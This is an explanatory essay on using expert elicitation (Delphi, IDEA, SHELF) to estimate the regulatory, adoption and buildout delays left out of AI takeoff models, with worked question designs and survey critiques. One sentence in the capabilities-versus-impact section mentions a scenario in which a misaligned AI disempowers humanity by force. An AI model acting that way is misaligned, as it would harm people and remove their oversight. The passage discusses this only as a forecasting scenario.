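# Expert elicitation of the delays that could slow an AI takeoff

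## AI takeoff models, the delays they leave out, and why experts are asked

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability and economic effect. Researchers disagree widely about how long it would last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff in 2014 as the time from human-level to superintelligent AI (cited in the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). He called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

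Takeoff models try to quantify the speed of takeoff from inputs such as compute (the computing power used to train and run AI), research effort and automation. Most treat these technical inputs in detail but include little about the surrounding world. A hospital may need a regulator's approval before it can use a new system, a bank may need years to reorganise its work, and a data centre needs a power supply. Such frictions delay or weaken the effect of an AI capability after it exists, or slow the inputs needed to build it. Their size is mostly unknown. Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for asking experts to express their uncertainty about such quantities in numbers and combining their answers.

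### What a takeoff model computes

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, is a good place to see the machinery. Davidson treats takeoff time as a distance divided by a speed. The distance runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The unit is effective compute:

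effective compute = quality of software × chip performance per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess is that crossing the distance takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four factors of ten. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow by about half a factor of ten a year, so takeoff would last 4 / 0.5 = 8 years.

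That sum leaves out the work AI does along the way. If AI automates a share x of tasks, people can move to the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), or 1.25 at 20% automation and 2 at 50%. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. Under Davidson's guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit output, this raises the factor to at most 1/(1 − x)³, or about 2 at 20% automation and 8 at 50%. The same arithmetic applies to research, where automation speeds up progress and so brings further automation sooner. In the full model, which adds several bottlenecks that the simple division omits, takeoff lasts about 12 years without AI automation and about 5 with it. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

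Whether the feedback can keep itself going is a separate matter from how fast it starts. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reduce it to elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in an input. Let *a* be the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the discovery of further improvements, *b* the effect of AI capability on that discovery, and *c* the effect of efficiency on capability. With human labour and compute held fixed, progress accelerates by itself only if

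a + b × c > 1

Growth fades below 1. Their rough calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of model ability. To sustain an acceleration, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By that estimate, the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration in September 2026, though they think it is strengthening.

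### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's 20% and 100% milestones describe what AI *could* do. "Readily" means that the change would be profitable and that organisations could make it within a year if they prioritised it, even if none has done so. The full *Takeoff speeds report* therefore distinguishes capabilities takeoff (how fast AI abilities improve around and beyond human level) from impact takeoff (how fast AI's actual effect on the world grows from significant to transformative). One measure of impact takeoff is the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%.

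A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. If regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of the economy and ease only over decades, a sudden jump in ability changes the world slowly. Impact can also outpace capability if delays shrink as AI improves. In Davidson's extreme case, rules hold AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned system disempowers humanity by force. He considers impact takeoff probably the more important of the two and the harder to forecast, since more factors affect it, and he warns that his own impact figures leave out various possible delays.

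### Regulation, adoption and physical buildout

Regulatory friction comes from licences, approvals and legal duties. According to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, AI reads medical scans more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants the software must deal with medical-device rules, malpractice liability, insurers' reimbursement codes and state credentialing boards. These obstacles limit the effect of the current AI model without delaying the next one.

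A rule that makes AI developers wait can delay takeoff by much more or much less time than the wait itself. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect with the takeoff model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, AI able to take over all AI research would arrive about 2 months later in the median case, and AI able to do almost any white-collar job 3.5 to 5 months later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reached its estimate for superintelligence (ASI) with the same group's model. Research continues during each wait with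 the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland also estimated that postponing a single pretraining run (the long first stage of training) by six weeks would cause a median delay of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

Adoption friction arises in the organisations that would use AI, as it did in factories that switched to electricity. Many early electric factories put one large motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came after owners rebuilt the floor around a motor for each machine, and according to AI Frontiers the whole transition took 40 years. Office work has a similar problem. Davidson cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found that most occupations contain some tasks that machine learning could do, that few consist entirely of such tasks, and that firms usually have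 to redesign jobs to get the benefit. Davidson expects little delay in AI research or chip production, because neither faces customers who distrust AI and both face fewer regulations.

The third family is the physical buildout of power, chips, data centres and robots. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that developers can use better software in research almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. A new chip design may need an upgraded or new factory before anybody can buy the chip, a delay that Davidson's model does include. Robots come in later, when AI is applied to physical work. As Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts it, "Even if capabilities jumped overnight, production would take time to catch up." Davidson's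 self-described wild guess is that unlimited human-level AI, with no additional machines or buildings, would raise world output only about sixfold.

Shortages of chips, power and data centres therefore slow the feedback loop itself, as do rules on training or on internal use. Product approvals, reorganisation at customer firms and robot production mainly delay the effects, but they can also slow the loop because sales pay for chips. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include this, so that the strength of the core loop plus that of the economic channels, through which higher output buys more compute and data, must exceed 1. With invented values of 0.70 for the core loop (in the rearranged form that the extended condition uses) and 0.35 for the economic channels, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates. If slow adoption halves the response of output to AI capability, the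 economic part falls to 0.175 and the total to 0.875, and the acceleration no longer sustains itself. Delays in banks and hospitals can therefore in principle slow AI research. The effect would probably be gradual, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic channels out of their own calibration.

### Why past delays do not settle the matter

AI Frontiers gives 20 years for computerisation, compared with the 40 for electrification, so the choice of precedent changes the estimate by a factor of two. A more serious problem is that neither technology did the kind of cognitive work that adoption requires. AI may automate compliance work, streamline approvals, and help plan how to reorganise a firm or lay out a factory. Delays might then shrink as AI improves, by an amount that does not appear in any historical series.

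The delays might also grow, because people who stand to lose their jobs can resist and governments can respond to alarming AI abilities with unprecedented rules. Davidson's estimates explicitly exclude an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution about catastrophic risk, such as holding back deployment for more than six months.

Current data are of limited help. US Census Bureau figures, as AI Frontiers reported them in May 2026, put AI implementation below 10% in most sectors, but this starting level doesn't show how adoption will develop. For AI research, Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more, could hold back progress. They calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about 1.5 years after full automation of AI research, provided that the returns to research stay at their estimated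 levels and no other bottleneck emerges. The second condition is an assumption about frictions, whose size someone has to estimate.

### Ignoring, guessing, borrowing or asking

Leaving the delays out is easiest, but it can produce figures that the modellers themselves do not believe. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that Epoch AI's growth model, GATE, projects 23% growth for 2027 on its default settings, which they consider extremely unlikely. The projection is this high even though *GATE* (2025) already includes adjustment costs for expanding compute and other capital. With three more frictions switched on, including a pessimistic assumption about workers changing tasks, growth was still 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho also caution that the more bottlenecks a modeller adds to lower a result, the more the modeller may be forcing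 the result. That is a good reason to get estimates of each friction's size from people who do not know how it will affect the model's output.

Instead, takeoff models usually rely on a single modeller's judgement. Davidson says he adjusted his results by eye. He made takeoff about 30% longer in general to account for lags in deploying AI in research, moving workers and gathering data, and separately gave about 10% more probability to a takeoff of under a year. These changes nearly cancel at the median, which moves from 2.9 years to 3, but the 90th percentile moves from 12.5 years to 20. A reader who expects power shortages to add two years and regulation to add none cannot tell which part of the 30% to change. The AI Futures Project likewise says that some parameters in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

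When a modeler borrows a lag from an earlier technology, others can check the figure. But the figure depends mostly on which technology the modeler chose, and it doesn't reflect any doubt about whether that precedent applies to AI.

Asking experts has a poor reputation in this field. The AI Futures Project does not rely heavily on expert surveys, because experts disagree and most seem to have thought little about forecasting human-level AI. It cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition, and whose answers shifted with the form of the question. This is a serious objection to asking AI researchers when human-level AI will arrive, but a weaker one to asking experts about delays. Nobody has seen a takeoff, but an engineer who has spent twenty years connecting large sites to the grid has seen many such projects finish. It is uncertain how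 well that experience carries over to a world with much better AI, so a study should ask the engineer for an estimate and how uncertain it is, and test how far to trust both answers.

### How experts state uncertainty

Elicitation studies usually ask experts for quantiles, which are values that the true answer has a stated probability of falling below. Suppose an engineer estimates how many months a particular data centre will wait for its grid connection, and gives 12 months as the 5% quantile, 30 as the 50% quantile (the median) and 72 as the 95% quantile. The engineer then sees a 5% chance of a wait under 12 months and a 5% chance of one over 72. The range from 12 to 72 months is therefore a 90% credible interval, meaning the engineer thinks the wait has a 90% chance of falling within it.

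It takes a set of answers to test whether those probabilities are reliable. Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If the engineer gives 90% intervals for 20 finished projects without knowing the results, about 18 should contain the true value, with about one true value falling below its interval and one above. If the questions are independent, a well-calibrated expert would capture 11 or fewer only about six times in 100,000. An engineer who captured only 11 would therefore likely be overconfident, and the 12-to-72-month interval would probably be too narrow as well. Calibration alone is not enough, because an expert who always answers "between one day and a century" will almost never miss but tells a modeller nothing useful.

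Three methods for collecting such judgements are common in the literature. In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. In Cooke's classical model, the analyst also asks questions with known answers and gives more weight to experts whose intervals are both well calibrated and informative. In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to future events, and the organisers score them on the outcomes.

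## Writing friction questions that experts can answer

Experts cannot put a number on the statement "regulation will slow things down", because two people who agree with it may be thinking of different countries, rules and lengths of time. To turn it into a quantity, the analyst has to specify the events that begin and end the measured period, the place, the unit, and the person or data source that will be used to determine what happened.

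Ronald Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988) introduced the clarity test, the usual check for such questions. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who knows the whole future, including every newspaper and instrument reading. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what was meant. Howard later added that the clairvoyant has no judgement, so questions that use words like "widespread" or "burdensome" fail.

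Questions that look precise are often ambiguous. To answer "When will AI do half of customer support in the US?", the clairvoyant would have to ask whether to measure support by the number of enquiries or by the time people would need to handle them. Suppose AI handles the easier 60 of every 100 enquiries, which would each take a person 3 minutes, and the other 40 take a person 15 minutes each. AI then does 60% of the work by number of enquiries, but only 23% by human time (180 of 780 minutes).

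"How many years of delay will regulation cause?" fails for a different reason. The clairvoyant knows what will happen, but the answer depends on what would have happened without the regulation. Such questions can still be useful for policy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others how much each of six policies would change US output. But no later statistic will directly show whose answer was right. For a friction, it is safer to ask about an interval that somebody will observe, such as the months between an application and an approval, and then use the model to calculate its effect.

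Vague wording has caused trouble in real elicitations. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covered two flame retardants, the experts warned that misread questions might have influenced the answers, and they defined "policy action" differently from one another. The word "regulation" is at least as open to interpretation. The review *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* lists sensitivity to ambiguous questionnaires among the standing criticisms of Delphi and similar methods. It argues, though, that good design and documentation can overcome most of these problems or at least expose them.

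### One question for each family of friction

For regulation, a bad question would be "How long will regulation hold up medical AI?" It has no country, no product and no end. A better version is:

> Suppose an AI system exists that reads adult chest X-rays as accurately as the median US radiologist, at no greater cost. The delay starts on the day a company first announces that it has applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell such a system for use without a radiologist's review. It ends on the day the FDA first authorises any company's system for that use. (a) What is the probability that the delay is longer than 15 years? (b) If it is shorter, what are your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for its length in months? Company announcements and the FDA's published decisions settle the dates.

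This covers only part of the regulatory delay. The company may have spent years on trials before it applied, and a hospital may still face state rules and insurers afterwards. Each of those stages needs its own question, covering the time from where the previous one ends, so that no period is left out or counted twice.

"When will AI take over customer support?" is a bad adoption question, because it mixes the arrival of the ability with its use and leaves "take over" undefined. It could become:

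> The delay begins when an AI system first becomes available that handles phone and chat enquiries as reliably as the median human agent, at a computing cost no higher than the agent's pay for the same work. It ends when AI first does half of this work in the United States over a full calendar year, measured by the time human agents would have needed. Three labour economists, named in advance, decide both dates by majority. (a) What is the probability that the delay lasts more than 30 years? (b) If it lasts 30 years or less, what are your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for its length in years?

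For physical buildout, "How fast can data centres grow?" leaves open whether growth means buildings, chips or electricity. It also leaves open whether "can" refers to what builders could deliver or what customers will order. A version that settles both is:

> Suppose that once AI first becomes able to do almost any job that a person can do remotely, buyers order all the data-centre capacity that US builders can deliver, at up to twice the 2026 price. By what percentage will capacity in operation grow during the third full calendar year after AI reaches that point? Measure capacity as the electrical power available to computing equipment, in megawatts. Give your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The correct answer will be the median estimate of three energy analysts named in advance.

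The assumption about buyers rules out slow capacity growth caused by low demand, because a takeoff model needs the limit on supply. The third year leaves time for projects that begin after the capability arrives.

The appendix to Karger and colleagues' paper has good examples of the detailed definitions and rules a question needs. One question, about the yearly recurring revenue of the top AI company, defines an AI company as one that earns more than half its revenue from AI models, tools or services, and lists firms that do not count. If there is no official revenue figure, it uses the median figure from at least three business news outlets. However, one question about wealth refers to the richest "individuals" while the explanation below it refers to households, a slip noted in one of the paper's footnotes.

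Their rule for questions that stop making sense is harder to recommend. Respondents were to enter an unemployment rate of 0% if they thought nobody would be working or looking for work. In the pooled numbers, that answer looks the same as a forecast that everyone who wants a job will have one. Asking separately for the probability of such a case, as in part (a) of the questions above, avoids the confusion.

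### Choosing the unit

*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking for quantities that the expert might observe directly. It also found little empirical evidence for almost all choices of method, so this advice is sensible but unproven. For example, a grid engineer could be asked how many months large sites wait for a connection, because they have seen those waits. The modeller should then convert the answer into a reduction in the growth rate of effective compute, which no engineer has seen.

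| Unit | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Months or years of delay | Approvals, permits, single construction projects | No value exists if the end event never comes |
| Share of work done by AI at a set time | Spread through firms and occupations | The modeller must assume a curve between the dates |
| Maximum annual growth of capacity | Power, chips, robots | Experts must imagine that demand never runs short |
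| Probability of a complete block | Bans, moratoria, refused permits | Small probabilities are very sensitive to the answer format |

A question can ask for an approval delay in years because an approval happens on one day. Adoption is gradual, so asking how many years it will take to reach half gives a model only one point on the curve. Asking what share AI will do at each of two dates gives it two points. If an expert expects AI to do 10% of a job after two years and 50% after six, a logistic (S-shaped) curve through those points reaches 90% after ten. The modeller assumes this shape, and asking about a third date would help to test it.

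Delay is a poor unit for buildout because it depends on how much people want to build. At 20% growth a year, capacity doubles in 3.8 years and grows tenfold in 12.6. At 50%, doubling takes 1.7 years and tenfold growth takes 5.7. A single figure for "the delay from power shortages" would be right for only one target, while a growth limit works for any target as long as the limit doesn't change.

The probability of a complete block needs its own question because some experts think the event may never happen, and a question that accepts only years forces them to enter a number anyway. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers from a large survey of AI researchers, which asked how many years it would take for the automation of all occupations to become 50% likely. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years, so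 a few people must have entered enormous numbers, in effect answering "never".

Quantiles have the same problem. An engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a permit never comes can't give a 95% quantile, because no number of months is long enough. Asking separately whether the permit will come within a set period, and how long it will take if it does, solves this, and the two answers are easy to combine. If an expert gives a 20% chance of no permit within 15 years, and a median of 30 months if it comes within that time, the overall chance of a permit within 30 months is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

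### Holding AI's ability fixed

Suppose two experts both predict that AI will do half of US customer support by 2035. One expects AI to be capable of the work in 2027 and firms to take eight years to adopt it. The other expects AI to be capable in 2033 and firms to take two years. They give the same forecast even though their estimates of the adoption delay differ by a factor of four.

A takeoff model makes the problem worse, because it already projects when the ability arrives. If it projects 2029, half of the work passes to AI in 2037 with the first expert's delay and in 2031 with the second's. A modeller who knew only the shared date of 2035 might treat the nine years from 2026 as the delay, add them to 2029 and get 2038, which counts the wait for the ability twice.

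Karger and colleagues make the same point about economic forecasts, which combine predictions of what AI will be able to do and how it will spread. They told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay use. By their analysis, most of the disagreement about the long-run economy was about the effects of very capable AI rather than how soon it would exist. If that holds for frictions too, a survey that doesn't specify what AI can do will obscure much of what it is meant to measure.

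The starting capability must also pass the clarity test. Karger and colleagues count an ability as reached once a system can perform the task about as reliably as professionals do, at a computing cost no higher than a suitable 2025 professional's pay for the same time. Other surveys use an earlier starting point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), for example, called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. The starting dates under these two definitions can differ by most of a year, which matters little for a friction lasting twenty years but is a large error for a friction lasting two years.

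Experts should also answer the same question for two or three levels of AI ability, since a friction may shrink or grow as AI improves, and answers for one level can't show which. For customer support, the levels could be AI that can do this job and little else, AI that can do almost any remote job, and AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. If an expert's medians for these levels were nine, five and three years, a study that asked only about the lowest level would use nine years for the whole takeoff and make its later stages too slow. For the FDA question, the answers might rise instead, say from 18 months to 24 to 40, if the expert thinks that alarming abilities will make regulators more cautious.

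Experts' answers also depend on what they assume AI does after the clock starts. If the question leaves this open, experts will add their own forecasts of further progress, and two of them may again give the same number for different reasons. Karger and colleagues fixed AI's ability at the end of 2030 but also asked about the economy in 2050, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about AI progress in the twenty years between. Researchers can instead ask experts to assume that AI stays at the stated level until the clock stops. This suits a model that recalculates the delay as AI improves, but AI will almost certainly not stay there, so nobody will be able to score the answer. Researchers can reasonably hold AI fixed in the questions that supply the model's inputs and add a few questions without that assumption, which can be scored later.

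More levels also mean more work for the experts. Three frictions at three levels, with three quantiles each, require 27 numbers, not counting any questions about blocks. Karger and colleagues' survey took respondents eight hours on average. An analyst can first ask the experts which conditions are worth the effort. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a process in which experts build simplified networks of forecasting questions, chosen for how informative they are about a larger question.

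### All tasks or all occupations

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the best-known evidence that a question's wording changes experts' answers, and the AI Futures Project cites it as a reason not to rely heavily on experts. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked one random group when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines would be able to do so for every *occupation*. The pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks, but not until 2116 for occupations.

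An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the task and occupation forecasts, since 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point out that the questions differed in other ways. Only the task group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go.

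Both versions contained the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," but the word "occupation" may still have made respondents think of licences, customers and workplaces. If so, their dates for the capability already included some friction. A friction study that measures delays from "AI able to do the job of a radiologist" runs the same risk. A safer starting point is when AI can perform a specified list of tasks.

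The form of the answer mattered too. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability for a given year. For the all-tasks milestone, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. The same experts may therefore give different estimates of friction if asked "In how many years will half of this work be done by AI?" rather than "How likely is it that AI will do half of this work within five years?" Grace and colleagues included both forms and combined them, so the result at least does not depend on an arbitrary choice between them.

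Readers may not see authors' caveats. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found 7 that reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date.

### The dispute over the panel's scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of AI experts. One question in its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The report then stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

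In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. The survey had no option for little or no progress, and Bouchard argued that the list could bias answers towards faster progress by suggesting that this much was the minimum.

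One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers any outcome slower than the slow scenario, and that the panelists could understand this. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Other survey questions covered a wider range, and some people had complained that the slow scenario had already come true. The author did agree that the report should have included the words "best matching" when it gave the results.

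These replies explain the design but do not measure its effect. Bouchard answered that only a second version of the question, given to other respondents, could show how much the list had influenced people. That is correct whether or not the slow scenario was too ambitious. A friction study has the same problem if it offers bands such as "under 5 years", "5 to 10" and "over 10", because the bands suggest a normal range. Asking experts for their own quantiles avoids this.

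The more serious error was to report a share of panelists as a probability. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed with worked examples how far apart the two can be. Imagine an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and with 20% probability if it is not. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

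0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

The actual question was about the *share* of panelists. Suppose the same expert expects 86% of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. The average share is 0.23 × 0.86 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.35. This is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule, squared error, because the mean minimizes expected squared error. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%. So an expert who puts the chance of rapid progress at 23% could correctly answer 36%, 35% or 20%. It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The full text was three and a half pages long, and one panelist, an experienced forecaster, admitted to having misread it.

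The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design to titotal, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", but a forecast of the panel's 2030 vote can be checked against the result. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that an expert who will call any future "rapid" can still usefully predict what the others will say. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but replied that one number cannot separate what experts believe about AI from what they believe about the panel. titotal suggested asking for the plain probability first and then adding questions that can be scored.

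In a survey launched in October 2025, shortly before the complaint, Karger and colleagues instead asked for the probability that each scenario would be "the most commonly selected option" among a panel of experts. That is a true probability, but by titotal's arithmetic it can still differ from the expert's own view of AI (36% against 23% in the example). The question also included the earlier panel's average answers, which may have drawn respondents' answers towards them.

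A friction study that relies on named judges, as the adoption and buildout questions above do, has a mild form of this problem, because experts may adjust their answers based on how they expect the judges to decide. This effect is smaller when the judges' task is closer to counting.

### Trying the questions out

Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) treats repeated refinement and testing as part of developing an elicitation. Katja Grace's *FAQ* (2025) on the survey of AI researchers describes one practical way to do this. Her team had test respondents take the survey while explaining aloud how they interpreted each question and worked out an answer. The team also deliberately kept several wordings, because earlier rounds had shown that answers depended on the wording. Two or three people from each field who will not be on the final panel could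 test the questions about frictions in the same way. If a test respondent asks whether "half of the work" means enquiries or hours, the question needs another draft.

Testing matters most for very small probabilities. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The panel report's author replied that low probabilities are especially hard to measure, and that the result does not show that all survey answers depend so heavily on format. The distinction is fair, but a permanent ban on data centres may also have a very low probability, so an analyst who asks about one should try both formats.

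The experts in the flame-retardant study also complained that their questionnaire let them mark "very low confidence" but not "I don't know" or "out of my expertise", a difference they considered very important. A radiologist who knows nothing about grid connections should be able to skip a question about them, so that the radiologist's guess isn't pooled with the grid engineer's estimate.

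## Delphi panels and moderated group elicitation

Experts can learn a lot from each other, but in an ordinary meeting the most senior or talkative person may decide the answer. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, to let experts learn from each other without one person dominating. RAND had already studied how to average individual opinions, and in 1953 the two added repeated rounds with feedback. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), their first journal account of the method, gave the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

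Dalkey (1969) explained in *The Delphi Method* what each part of the procedure is meant to prevent. Anonymous questionnaires limit the influence of dominant people, since how much a person talks has little to do with what they know. Between rounds the organisers send out a summary, which leaves out the kind of talk in meetings that serves personal or group interests. The final result is a statistic, usually the median, so participants don't have to agree and a dissenter's answer still counts.

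### Whom to ask and how many

Each friction needs its own panel.

| Friction | People to recruit | Interests to record |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Current and former permitting officials and product reviewers, companies' regulatory staff, lawyers | Pending applications, loyalty to an agency |
| Adoption | Economists of technology diffusion, managers who have introduced new systems in large firms | Consulting income, jobs at risk |
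| Physical buildout | Grid and construction engineers, equipment makers | Contracts, orders, subsidies |

One or two AI developers should join each panel. They can explain how the assumed AI could speed up a permit or a building project, though few of them have experience with either. The World Economic Forum's *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026) lists groups whose decisions affect how technologies spread. The list can serve as a checklist, and it includes insurers and standards bodies, which are easy to forget.

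Experience, publications and peers' recommendations are poor predictors of good judgement, according to *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues. The guide, which covers a later relative of Delphi, advises recruiting anyone who can understand the questions, with as much variety in background as possible. It suggests 10 to 20 people, although the gains are small beyond 6 to 12. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends four to eight for a group that meets.

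Organisers must invite many more people than they need. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) invited 113 people to take part in an Australian defence study, *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, and 20 finished. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) invited 20 people for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* and got complete answers from seven. At those rates, filling a panel of eight takes between 23 and 45 invitations.

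Nearly everyone who knows how long a grid connection takes works for an organisation that gains or loses from the wait. Excluding them all would leave a panel without the relevant experience, so it is better to record each person's employer, shareholdings and public positions on AI before the first round, and to recruit people whose interests differ. Public positions matter because people without any formal conflict of interest still favour evidence that fits their beliefs and overrate the chance of outcomes they want, as Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*.

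The direction of the bias can be hard to guess. An AI company's employee might favor short estimates of the delays, which attract investors, or long ones, which make new rules seem less urgent. The analyst can calculate the result with and without each interested group and publish both if they differ much. O'Hagan suggests asking people whose views are too firm for a discussion to submit written evidence instead of joining the panel.

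### From the first estimates to the stopping rule

In the first round, experts answer alone and write down their reasons. They may consult documents and outsiders but not other panellists. About two weeks, plus another week or two for late replies, is usually enough.

The organisers then send the results back to the experts. RAND's experiments used the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which people outside the middle half had to defend their answers or reconsider them. This brings out unusual knowledge, but it makes dissent more work than agreement. Asking everyone for reasons from the start removes that difference.

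Organisers can also show every individual answer. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* that this improved accuracy about as much as showing only the average. For estimates of delays, the full set is more useful because a summary can hide a split in the panel. If half the panel expects a delay of 2 years and the other half expects 12, the median is 7 years, which no panellist expects.

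After reading the answers and arguments, the experts revise their estimates privately. The process can stop when they agree or after a fixed number of rounds. According to Soares and colleagues, studies that wait for consensus have set the threshold anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement. Such a rule gives experts a reason to give in, and they may lose interest if agreement takes too long. The European Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi instead fixes the number of rounds and averages the final estimates, even if the experts still disagree.

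Two rounds of estimates are probably enough. In an experiment reported in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016), groups of six estimated proportions three times and saw each other's answers in between. The median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange, but only to 9.8 after the second. A friction study could plan for two rounds and add a third only if the panel finds a fault in the question.

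### IDEA and the Sheffield framework

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It keeps the two private rounds but adds a moderated discussion between them, in person or online. The experts use the discussion to share evidence and check whether they have read the question the same way, but they don't have to agree. The analyst then averages the second-round estimates, or weights them by each expert's tested performance, as in Cooke's classical model.

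When estimating quantities under IDEA, experts also give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess, and finally how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The analyst rescales all the ranges to a common confidence level, such as 90%. In earlier experiments, participants were less overconfident with this method than when they gave ranges for a fixed confidence level.

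The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, ends with one distribution that the whole group accepts. Experts first write down their own judgements, then reveal and discuss them. The facilitator then asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Experts can answer this without giving up their own opinions. O'Hagan, one of the framework's developers, has never seen a group fail to agree on this basis.

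Much depends on the facilitator, who has to draw out quiet members, stop people from repeating themselves, and keep an argument from gaining weight just because two people make it. SHELF's website suggests that an untrained facilitator can manage by following the documentation. O'Hagan's article says the facilitator must have expertise in elicitation, which is the safer advice for a subject as contentious as AI.

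In a British workshop that O'Hagan led in 2014, five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 would change by 2035. Four of them had privately put the chance of a rise above 4% at 25% or more, yet the group settled on 20%. O'Hagan questioned this and the experts had reasons, but nobody wrote them down, so a reader can't tell whether the experts had learned something from the discussion or just become overconfident.

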